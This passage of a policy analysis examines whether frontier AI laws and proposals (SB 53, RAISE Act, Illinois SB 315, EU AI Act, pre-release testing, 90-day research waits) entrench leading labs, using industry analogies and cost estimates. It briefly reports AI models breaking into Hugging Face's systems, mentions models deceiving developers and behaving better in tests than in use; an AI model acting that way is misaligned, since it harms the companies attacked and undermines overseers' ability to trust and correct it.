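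Philip Morris may have had other reasons for its support, such as wanting predictable rules or a better reputation. The exemption also covered its rivals' old cigarettes, so it protected existing brands from new ones without giving Marlboro any special status. The FDA didn't announce its first decisions on new cigarettes until 2013, four years after the law passed, and the first two approvals went to Lorillard.

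E-cigarettes were a harder test, because most had arrived too late for the exemption. The FDA extended its rules to them in 2016 and required applications by September 2020. Within a year of that deadline it had rejected more than 900,000 flavoured products, many of them from small companies. By the middle of 2023, all the e-cigarettes it had authorised belonged to three big tobacco companies, one of which had bought its brand after the approval. The rule had kept out the small companies that obeyed it, while shops sold large numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly made in China.

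### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Industry | Type of rule | Effect on entry | Effect on leaders' pace | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Proof of safety and efficacy before sale | Far fewer companies launched new drugs | Slower, but much less so than small companies | Good on company size; fair on how much the law caused |
| Medical devices | Review before sale, stricter for riskier devices | Small companies seldom went first; easier rules brought entrants | Pioneers waited longer; easier rules sped up established companies too | Good, but only for familiar devices when rules eased |
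| Airlines | Licences for routes and control of fares | No new trunk carrier in four decades | Costs stayed high; rivalry in service and aircraft continued | Very good on entry; weak on pace |
| Nuclear power | Permission to build and run, with changing requirements | Expensive for new designs | Much slower | Good on delay; weak on the share due to rules |
| Aircraft | Certification of designs, with many checks delegated | Some protection, but development costs matter more | Favours updating old designs | Weak |
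| Tobacco | Permission for new products, exemption for old ones | Protected existing brands from legal newcomers | Little useful evidence | Fair on entry; very weak on pace |

Requiring permission often protected established companies, but there is no good evidence that it made them develop new products faster in any of these industries. It slowed them in drugs, medical devices and nuclear power. This weakens the critics' combined claim that regulation entrenches leading labs rather than slowing them, but not the claim that it entrenches them.

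Frontier AI resembles these industries in some ways that would help a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs, including that the regulator can identify the companies and see what they are developing. Frontier training needs so much computing power that few companies can afford it and outsiders may be able to detect it. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may depend on an industry having few companies. If so, licensing would be easiest to run in the kind of market that critics fear it would create.

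A frontier AI model is much harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after the regulator has approved it. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on how often they occur. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

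Approval time matters even more. By the late 1960s, the FDA took an average of 27 months to approve a new drug. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab that waited that long would release a model trained with less than a twentieth of the compute then available. A drug company can rely on a patent while it recovers its costs. An AI regulator's approvals would be worthless if its trials took that long, so a realistic test would take weeks and do correspondingly less damage to entrants. The regulator could ask for longer studies after release, but the drug industry's record on those is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

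An unapproved drug is also of little use to the company that invented it, whereas an unreleased AI model can help its developer build the next one. A rule that required permission only for sale could therefore delay a lab's products and revenue while its research continued. A rule would have to cover training or internal use to slow that research directly, and none of these six industries offers a close precedent for that.

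Foreign companies can also avoid American rules more easily in AI than in drugs or nuclear power. The FDA could influence drug makers everywhere because they wanted American customers, and electricity companies can't import finished nuclear plants. But a developer abroad can publish an open-weight model that Americans download within hours. If American rules held back the leading labs and foreign developers ignored them, the result might resemble the e-cigarette market, with its shops full of unauthorised products, more than the drug industry after 1962.

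## What frontier AI laws cost and whom they exempt

No frontier AI law passed so far makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval, as a drug company must. California, New York and Illinois have transparency laws, and the European Union also requires developers of the largest models to test and secure them. If these laws entrench the leading labs, they probably do so through compliance costs, so it matters how large those costs are and which companies must pay them.

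### Who has to do what

The three state laws classify models and companies the same way. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a chip). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, such a model. It counts as a large frontier developer and has much heavier duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

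| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Lighter duties begin at | Heavier duties begin at | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 10^26 operations | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
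| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | 10^26 operations | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No lighter tier | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | 72 hours |

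*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must also send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. These requirements add work, but the company writes its own safety standards and faces no waiting period, since it may publish the required report on the day it releases the model.

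New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act is now close to California's law. A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the programme's costs. This requirement resembles licensing, except that the filing involves no judgement about safety, according to Gluck's clause-by-clause *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, about what Anthropic was earning every half second in August 2026.

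Under a requirement Illinois added in July 2026, each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that few candidates will have both the technical knowledge and the required independence. It expects no significant new spending for more than a year from developers that already comply in California and New York.

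The European Union's law covers much smaller models and has no revenue threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. At 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The AI Office can also impose the additional duties on developers of smaller models that it considers dangerous enough.

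European penalties are far larger, too. A breach of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate. New York and Illinois can fine a developer $3 million for a repeat violation. Under the EU Act, the developer of a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be nearly $2 billion. A percentage fine hurts large and small companies about equally, but a €15 million fine could ruin a small developer.

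SB 1047 would have cost developers more than any of the three state laws. According to CSIS, it would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have delayed a launch. Its successor dropped these provisions.

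The reporting duty in California's SB 53 costs developers very little, but it also doesn't restrain them much, because it doesn't cover even some break-ins by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law requires a report only if someone is hurt, a catastrophe occurs, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable there. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, now calls the gap in his law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't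 cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Does SB 53 exempt small companies?

In his August post, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs". He put the SB 53 threshold at $500 million. CSIS similarly reads SB 53 as covering only models whose developers earn at least that much.

That is wrong about SB 53. A company with $50 million in revenue, or none, is still a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must then:

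- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- let its safety staff report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and tell them about this right.

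These duties are light, because a company that already publishes a description of each model can add the required details to it. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so California can't use them to fine a smaller one for leaving out the report. The employee protections are easier to enforce, because a worker who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

Amodei's statement fits SB 1047 better. That bill exempted developers who spent less than $100 million on computing for a model, although it could have covered a company that spent $10 million modifying someone else's large model. It had no revenue exemption, so a lab that had borrowed or raised enough for one huge training run would have had the same duties as Google.

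The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from SB 53's heavier duties, to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. The final law raised that threshold to $500 million. A young company below it therefore doesn't have to pay for the same compliance department as OpenAI, contrary to what some critics imagine. But Amodei's error concerns the companies that matter most here, because a newcomer with little revenue and an enormous training run might catch the leading labs.

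### Estimates for other rules

The best-known cost estimate for the EU AI Act is that it may add 17% to development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats this claim and reports that compliance might cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models.

The 17% comes from a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission, before the draft law had any rules for general-purpose models. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The study assumed that a typical system cost about €170,000 to develop, and that a company with none of the necessary procedures in place would spend up to about €29,000, or 17% of that, to meet the requirements. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which a company can use for several products.

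The 17% figure is high because the study divided a mostly fixed cost by a small development budget. It describes the burden on a small software company fairly well, but not the burden on a frontier lab. At 17%, a model that cost $1 billion would need $170 million of compliance work, but a more expensive training run doesn't make the documents thousands of times longer. If compliance really did cost €400,000, it would be less than 0.05% of that budget.

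American estimates cover yet another set of rules. When California tightened its privacy regulations, the state's economists estimated that a required risk assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. New duties for companies that use automated decision-making would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or about $22,000 to $33,000.

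A closer precedent is a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Even if lawyers charging $500 an hour did all the work, that would cost each company about $170,000 a year. Trade groups said the bureau's estimate was much too low. The head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though it's unclear whether the rule would have covered that company.

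One comparison tested the official figures by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their estimates were generally much higher, and for the privacy risk assessments, Claude's and Grok's implied costs about ten times the official ones. Officials may underestimate paperwork, but the chatbots had no invoices or time sheets to work from and may have learned from the complaints about red tape that trade groups publish. A 2018 federal review of 200 official estimates found large errors in both directions.

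The comparison also appears to contain an arithmetic error. It puts the official ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion. But the state expected them to cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which comes to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years. The figures for automated decision-making are too high by the same factor of ten. If the chatbots' totals contain the same error, the ratio between the two sets of estimates could still be right even though the dollar amounts are wrong.

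### What SB 53 probably costs

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, although the law has been in force for eleven months. Law firms' guides describe the tasks without estimating their cost. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, for example, advises a large developer to set up a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, keep a register of catastrophic risks, open an anonymous reporting channel and prepare an incident procedure. Most of these tasks require a team, whose cost is easy to estimate roughly.

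Suppose a large developer employs ten people on compliance at $400,000 each and spends $1 million on outside lawyers, for a total of $5 million a year. An Illinois audit might add $2 million, bringing the total to $7 million. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold might need 500 hours for its reports, notices and incident procedure, which would cost $100,000 at $200 an hour.

The cost of a training run is easier to work out. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large run, so reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments, and newer chips would do it for less. A run at the EU's line of 10^25 would cost a tenth as much. The last row of the table uses an assumed cost of $2 million a year for a small developer to meet the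 EU's heavier duties, again only for illustration.

| Company | Yearly compliance cost | As a share of its money |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant with no revenue and a run of 10^26 operations, under state laws | $100,000 | 0.07% of the $140 million run |
| Company with revenue just over $500 million, under state laws | $7 million | 1.4% of revenue |
| Leading lab with $50 billion in revenue, under state laws | $7 million | 0.01% of revenue |
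| Small developer with a run of 10^25 operations, under EU law | $2 million | 14% of the $14 million run |

These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If costs were five times higher, the entrant under state law would still spend less than 0.4% of the price of its training run on compliance, and the cost to the leading lab would be negligible. But the company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 7% of it on compliance, and the small developer in Europe would spend more than two-thirds of the price of a training run. American state laws do little to keep entrants away from the frontier at any plausible cost. The critics have a much better case about the EU Act, which could discourage a small developer of fairly large models.

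SB 53 added even less than the $7 million to the leading labs' costs. According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they were paying for much of the work before California required it. A challenger without a framework would have to write one from scratch, which favours the leaders slightly. But it could copy the structure of the leaders' published frameworks, and the law would not require it to have one until its revenue passed $500 million.

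### Models that slip under the line

Anthropic's chief science officer revealed a weakness in all three state laws on December 4, 2026, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first long run.

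The laws still apply to Anthropic. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the largest ones may well exceed the line. Training one model above it is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But SB 53's requirements for a safety framework, model reports and incident reports cover only frontier models. If a Claude model is below the line, Anthropic would be publishing its safety tests voluntarily. SB 53's employee protections also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

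Few models from any company may be above the 10^26 threshold. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above the threshold could be higher because labs seldom disclose their training compute, but Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's compute.

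A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as the technology improves. Chips get cheaper, as O'Keefe and Frazier observed, so companies with less money can afford to cross it. Training methods also get better, so a lab with the best methods can build a frontier model without crossing it. Together, these trends could cause the threshold to cover the companies it was supposed to exempt and miss the leading labs. If a leading lab trains its best model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a challenger needs three times as many to match it, the challenger's model uses 1.8 × 10^26 and comes under the law, while the leader's equally capable model does not. In the United States, the revenue threshold reduces this problem because a challenger below $500 million has only the light duties. The EU's compute threshold is low enough to cover both models.

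A developer could also deliberately stay below the computing threshold. Moving work from the first long training run into later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, wouldn't help, because SB 53 counts those too. But the law doesn't say whether to count the computing that another model uses to write training data. Yew and colleagues list many ways to obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose, such as adding a human reviewer so that a product no longer counts as an AI system. They found little documented use of these methods so far. If the methods spread, they will probably help companies with experienced lawyers the most.

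Lawmakers knew the threshold would become outdated, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. The EU's AI Office can act by itself, which makes the European threshold harder to avoid but also harder for a small company to predict.

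### Growing past $500 million

A revenue threshold protects start-ups well until they grow past it. In the earlier example, a company just below the threshold has duties that cost $100,000, while a company just above it has duties that cost $7 million. A growing AI developer could therefore face the same problem as the mid-sized companies in Trebbi and colleagues' data.

The extra $6.9 million is only 1.4% of revenue, however, and few companies would turn down a big contract to avoid it. The threshold is also based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes it in March has until the following January to get ready. Illinois has the tightest deadline, since a company that qualifies after the leading labs must engage an auditor within 90 days, when the few qualified ones may already be busy. The leading labs had almost 18 months between the signing of the law and the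 start of audits in 2028. Latham & Watkins sensibly advise companies to start looking for an auditor before they qualify, but that means paying for compliance earlier than the law requires.

The Substack article *More on SB 53* points out that the threshold also counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer, while a lab that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would not. This is good for competition, since the lab is the more likely rival to OpenAI, but it makes less sense for safety, because the lab's model could be just as dangerous.

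A start-up can also lose its exemption by taking an investment that gives a large company control of it. The law combines the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer with $20 million in sales counts as large if Amazon controls it. An ordinary minority investment wouldn't have this effect.

New York and Illinois add to the costs above the threshold by charging large developers for the regulatory programme itself. If New York divided a $5 million bill equally among five companies, each would pay $1 million, whatever its size. Dividing the bill by revenue would do less to entrench the leaders, because the biggest labs would pay most of it.

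### Companies that modify or give away models

A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to read medical notes might use a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original. It is unclear from SB 53's definitions whether this would make the hospital a frontier developer. The law counts the original training run towards the adapted model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough to exceed the law's threshold. The better reading is that the hospital is exempt, because its own share is so small.

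Nelson Mullins nevertheless advises companies to list every general-purpose model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative computation used for each. A company could spend money on this and find that it never had any duties. The cost would be small for most businesses, but no exemption removes it, because a company has to do this work to learn whether it is exempt.

Under the European Commission's clearer guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. By contrast, an early version of New York's bill covered models "distilled" from larger ones, which means trained to imitate their answers, if the computing cost at least $5 million. New York later dropped that provision, which would have covered many more companies, including some of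 the cheaper challengers that a competition regulator would most want to keep in the market.

Developers that release open-weight models are affected more by what a law requires than by the cost of complying. Publishing a report before release is no harder for them than for anyone else. SB 53 requires protection only for unreleased weights, so a company can still give a finished model away. These developers worried about SB 1047 because it required the ability to shut a model down, which they can't do once others have downloaded copies. The final text limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, but many developers still feared liability for what others did with copies outside it. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some of the basic paperwork, but not from the heavier duties that apply at 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

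### Three states, one kind of law

A developer that sells across the United States may soon have to satisfy the laws of all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes these laws as a growing patchwork. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework.

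For now, Crowell & Moring are closer to the truth. The laws share thresholds and a definition of catastrophe, and one safety framework should satisfy all of them. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Developers must still make separate filings, such as a registration that they renew every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

Future changes could cost more than these differences do. New York has given a new state office the power to write detailed rules, and that office could interpret the shared language in its own way. Other states are considering bills with different thresholds. One in Michigan would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model's computing and over $100 million on all its models in a year. Each new definition means more legal advice for companies near a threshold, while the leading labs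 already know they are covered. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace the state laws with a single, lighter federal law, which would remove this cost and perhaps most of the duties too.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that a frontier law should apply to large AI companies based on characteristics of the company, as banking law does to banks, rather than the properties of any one model. The test might be a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

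They argue in part that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. New techniques make smaller models more capable, and some models improve when they use more compute to answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Kaplan's figures make this argument considerably stronger than it was in 2025.

They also argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves as a whole. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or thieves may steal research that would help them build a similar model. A rule about a finished model doesn't cover these risks well, but a rule about the company can require good security and honest reporting throughout its work.

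SB 53 is already partly a company-based law. It takes revenue into account and requires a framework for the company's frontier models that includes risks from internal use. But it applies only once a company trains a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the framework covers only models above that threshold. A company-based law with a spending test would cover Anthropic regardless of how much compute it used, so Anthropic would gain nothing by stopping a training run just short of the threshold.

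Such a law would also spare small companies more completely than SB 53 does. A university spin-off that managed to train a model above the threshold on a small research budget would have no duties. Newsom objected to that kind of gap when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would need a backup for those cases, perhaps a power to designate a particular developer, like the one the AI Office has.

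A rule based on AI research spending would still need a threshold, and a company could try to keep its reported spending below that threshold by moving research into a separate firm or labelling it as something else. Auditors have more practice checking budgets than counting computing operations, but what counts as AI research is open to argument.

Whether a law sets its threshold by revenue or by research spending matters most to a well-funded entrant. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, a lab that has raised $5 billion and has no customers is exempt from the heavier duties until it starts to sell. A threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending would cover it almost immediately. Compliance at $7 million a year would take 0.14% of the lab's funds annually, which is unlikely to stop it. A spending threshold would therefore close most of the safety gap without giving the leading labs much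 advantage, as long as compliance costs stayed about as low as they are now.

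## Proposals for mandatory testing and speed limits: who would bear the cost

The American laws passed so far mostly require paperwork, which a frontier lab can easily afford. Several proposals from 2026 would instead make companies wait, let outsiders into their offices, or stop them from training a model. None had become law by early December. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

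The table gives a rough idea of who would pay if each proposal took effect in the form its backers describe.

| Proposal | Leading lab | Challenger | Entrant | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Delays one product while others sell | Same delay above the threshold, with less income to cover it | Nothing until its first very large model, then a wait before any income | Same delay, with a higher risk of refusal |
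| Evaluators inside the company | Small cost | Nothing until it counts as a frontier company | Nothing | Same as for a challenger |
| 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build the next | Slower research | Nothing while it is behind | Nothing | Nothing while behind; a delayed release at the frontier |
| Shared limits on capability | Stops first and works out how to prove safety | Time to catch up, then its own proof | Nothing for years | Hardest proof, since users can remove safeguards |
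| Industry-funded regulator | Depends on how it sets fees | Depends on how it sets fees | Little, if fees follow revenue | Little, if fees follow revenue |
| White House accord | Very little | Nothing unless it signs | Nothing unless it signs | Nothing unless it signs |
| Antitrust exemption | Less legal risk in slowing down together | Gains if the leaders slow down alone | Much the same | Much the same |

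### Testing before release

In the testing plan he published in June, Amodei left open whether a government agency or private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, would run the tests. The power to block a model would cover only the four dangers on his list, with protection against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft and hire people to try to break in.

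In November he went further, proposing five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step, as well as a commercial release. Blocking training or internal use would address a weakness of drug-style approval, since an unreleased model can already help its developer with research.

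The time a test takes matters much more than its fee. Take the hypothetical entrant from earlier, which has $2 billion and spends $1 billion a year on staff and rented computers. If a test costs $5 million and lasts eight weeks, the company spends about $154 million while it waits, and its investors lose about $57 million in expected returns. The delay therefore costs roughly forty times as much as the fee. A leading lab pays the same fee but still earns revenue from its existing model during the test.

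That makes queues important, and queues are half of Sacks's objection. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with applications arriving at random and a tester who handles one at a time, the average time from application to result is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) years

where μ is the number of models the tester can handle in a year and λ is the number that arrive. Suppose it can handle 50. If 20 models arrive each year, the average wait is 12 days. With 45 it is 73 days, which would cost the entrant $200 million in running costs alone. At 49 it is a whole year, and above 50 the queue never stops growing. So Sacks is right that a testing agency could become a bottleneck, but only if it has too few staff or has to test too many models. A rule that reached only frontier models would probably send it a few dozen a year at most.

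The other half of his objection is that a supplier of small custom models may have many models to test, while a big lab may have only one model family. Suppose a supplier maintains 200 custom models, each bringing in $100,000 a year. Testing every one at $500,000 would cost $100 million, five times the supplier's annual revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier suggested a $10,000 ceiling for a tool that checks whether a law applies. Even at that amount per model, the total would be $2 million, a tenth of the supplier's annual revenue.

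Sacks's objection would hold against a rule that covered small custom models. But Amodei's June plan has a compute threshold, and a small model trained from scratch would fall far below it. A custom model built from a large open-weight one could exceed the threshold if the law adds the compute from the original training run to the customer's own, as parts of SB 53 do. A hospital's note-reader could then have to wait for testing. A drafter could prevent this with one sentence, like the European rule that ignores modifications using less than a third of the original compute. Suppliers of custom models have good reason to worry until a bill contains that sentence.

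In his August post, Amodei replies more broadly that tests can be stricter at the frontier than behind it. He also supported testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier. Stricter tests only at the frontier would spare most small developers, but someone has to measure a model's capability before deciding how thoroughly to test it. Compute is a poor substitute for that measurement now that some frontier models fall below the legal compute thresholds. A screening test would be better, provided it took days and cost little.

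A sliding scale still disadvantages challengers, because the tests get harder as they catch up. It also leaves some risks unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Applying equally strict rules to those models would impose costs on their developers.

For an open-weight developer, the risk of being refused permission to release a model probably matters more than the fee. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. It can reverse the release of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a sensible regulator would demand more certainty before an open-weight release. Amodei says he has "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he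 does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic argues that rigorous testing before release should settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders. That is a fair standard, but a developer that gives its model away has little or no income from it to pay for the testing.

Sacks also fears that China would pull ahead because it has no such constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. But those laws don't make frontier developers wait for a test, so they don't rebut Sacks's point about delay.

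### Evaluators with desks and badges

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab, with roughly an employee's access, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Six of them at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, whoever pays. That is a trivial amount for a frontier lab. A challenger with 100 employees might worry more about exposure, since six outsiders would see its unpublished methods and might later work for a competitor. Amodei would apply the requirement only to frontier companies, so most challengers would be exempt for now.

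Erick Erickson's column against AI regulatory capture, which he says Claude wrote almost entirely, objects that audits are a fixed cost, while legal liability grows with the harm a product can do. It faults Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability. The economic point is good, because a cost that grows with sales falls mostly on the leaders. But in November, Amodei opposed any weakening of liability and said that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks Anthropic's precautions are still badly inadequate, agrees with Amodei on both points. Under such a floor, though, companies near the thresholds would still have to pay lawyers to follow every state's rules as well as the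 federal ones.

### Ninety days, with numbers

Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would apply only to a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than its predecessors, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The developer could still sell the model during the wait, so it would burden an entrant much less than having to wait for approval before its first sale.

Who loses depends on whether the rule covers everyone. Axios reported that by late July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models. Suppose a challenger like Kimi's developer starts 90 days behind the leading labs, every company normally makes one day of progress per day, and the challenger's speed doesn't depend on what the leaders do. Suppose also that the newest model makes research 25% faster than the previous one did, so a lab that can't use it works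 at 80% of its normal speed.

| Rule for 90 days | Leaders gain | Challenger gains | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Leaders stop all progress | 0 | 90 days | 0 |
| Everyone stops all progress | 0 | 0 | 90 days |
| Leaders can't use their newest model for research | 72 days | 90 days | 72 days |
| Nobody can use their newest model for research | 72 days | 72 days | 90 days |

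A complete stop for the leaders alone would erase their advantage, while the same stop for everyone would preserve the ranking and set the whole field back three months. Amodei's wait is much milder than a stop because a lab can keep using its older models. Under his preferred version, which exempts companies that are catching up, each wait would cut the gap by 18 days. With a new frontier model every four months, the challenger would need five waits, or about 19 months, to catch up.

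These assumptions all favor the challenger. Challengers learn from the leaders' products and publications, so they would probably slow down too. If half of a challenger's progress came from imitation, a complete stop by the leaders would cut the gap only to 45 days. The leading labs also have unreleased models more powerful than those they sell, so a comparison of public models can understate their advantage. On the other hand, a challenger might be able to buy access to a leader's new model and use it for research that the leader wasn't yet allowed to do. Amodei's wording forbids using such a model to improve "future frontier AI models", which might not include a challenger's next model if that model would still be behind the frontier.

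By the same arithmetic, a rule that binds only the leaders can't delay the frontier by more than their lead over the nearest company it doesn't bind. If the leaders stopped for 120 days instead of 90, the challenger would catch up on day 90 and spend the last 30 days advancing the frontier, which would still be delayed by only 90 days. Amodei's version could bind an American challenger once it reached the frontier. Kimi's developer is Chinese, so binding it would require a Chinese rule or an international agreement.

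Helping challengers therefore conflicts with buying time, and the conflict gets worse as the gap between leaders and challengers narrows. Making every lab wait buys more time but gives challengers no chance to catch up. It wouldn't entrench the leaders in the usual sense, since their lead would stay the same size. But a challenger with two years of funding would spend part of it working more slowly, which a lab with $50 billion in revenue can more easily afford.

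An open-weight developer at the frontier would face a different burden. Anyone could use its model for AI research as soon as it published the parameters, so it could obey the speed limit only by delaying the release for 90 days. Its closed competitors would be selling their models during that time.

### Would it slow anyone down?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland put Amodei's numbers into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. He made the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The table gives his median estimates, which come from very wide distributions.

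| Wait before a model may help with AI research | Status | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Each wait delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by somewhat less than twice that, except the 14-day wait, which delays the second by about twice its length. The waits don't simply add up from one model to the next, because research continues during each wait. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait, and he would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, probably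 an international agreement too.

Anthropic is adopting the shorter version voluntarily. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. On the assumptions of the 90-day example, Anthropic would lose about three days of progress per model against competitors that didn't do the same, compared with 18 days for a 90-day wait. That may be why Amodei wants a law for the longer one. Three days is a very small loss for a company that considers the danger this serious, and we will learn little from the experiment about how a lab copes with a three-month wait.

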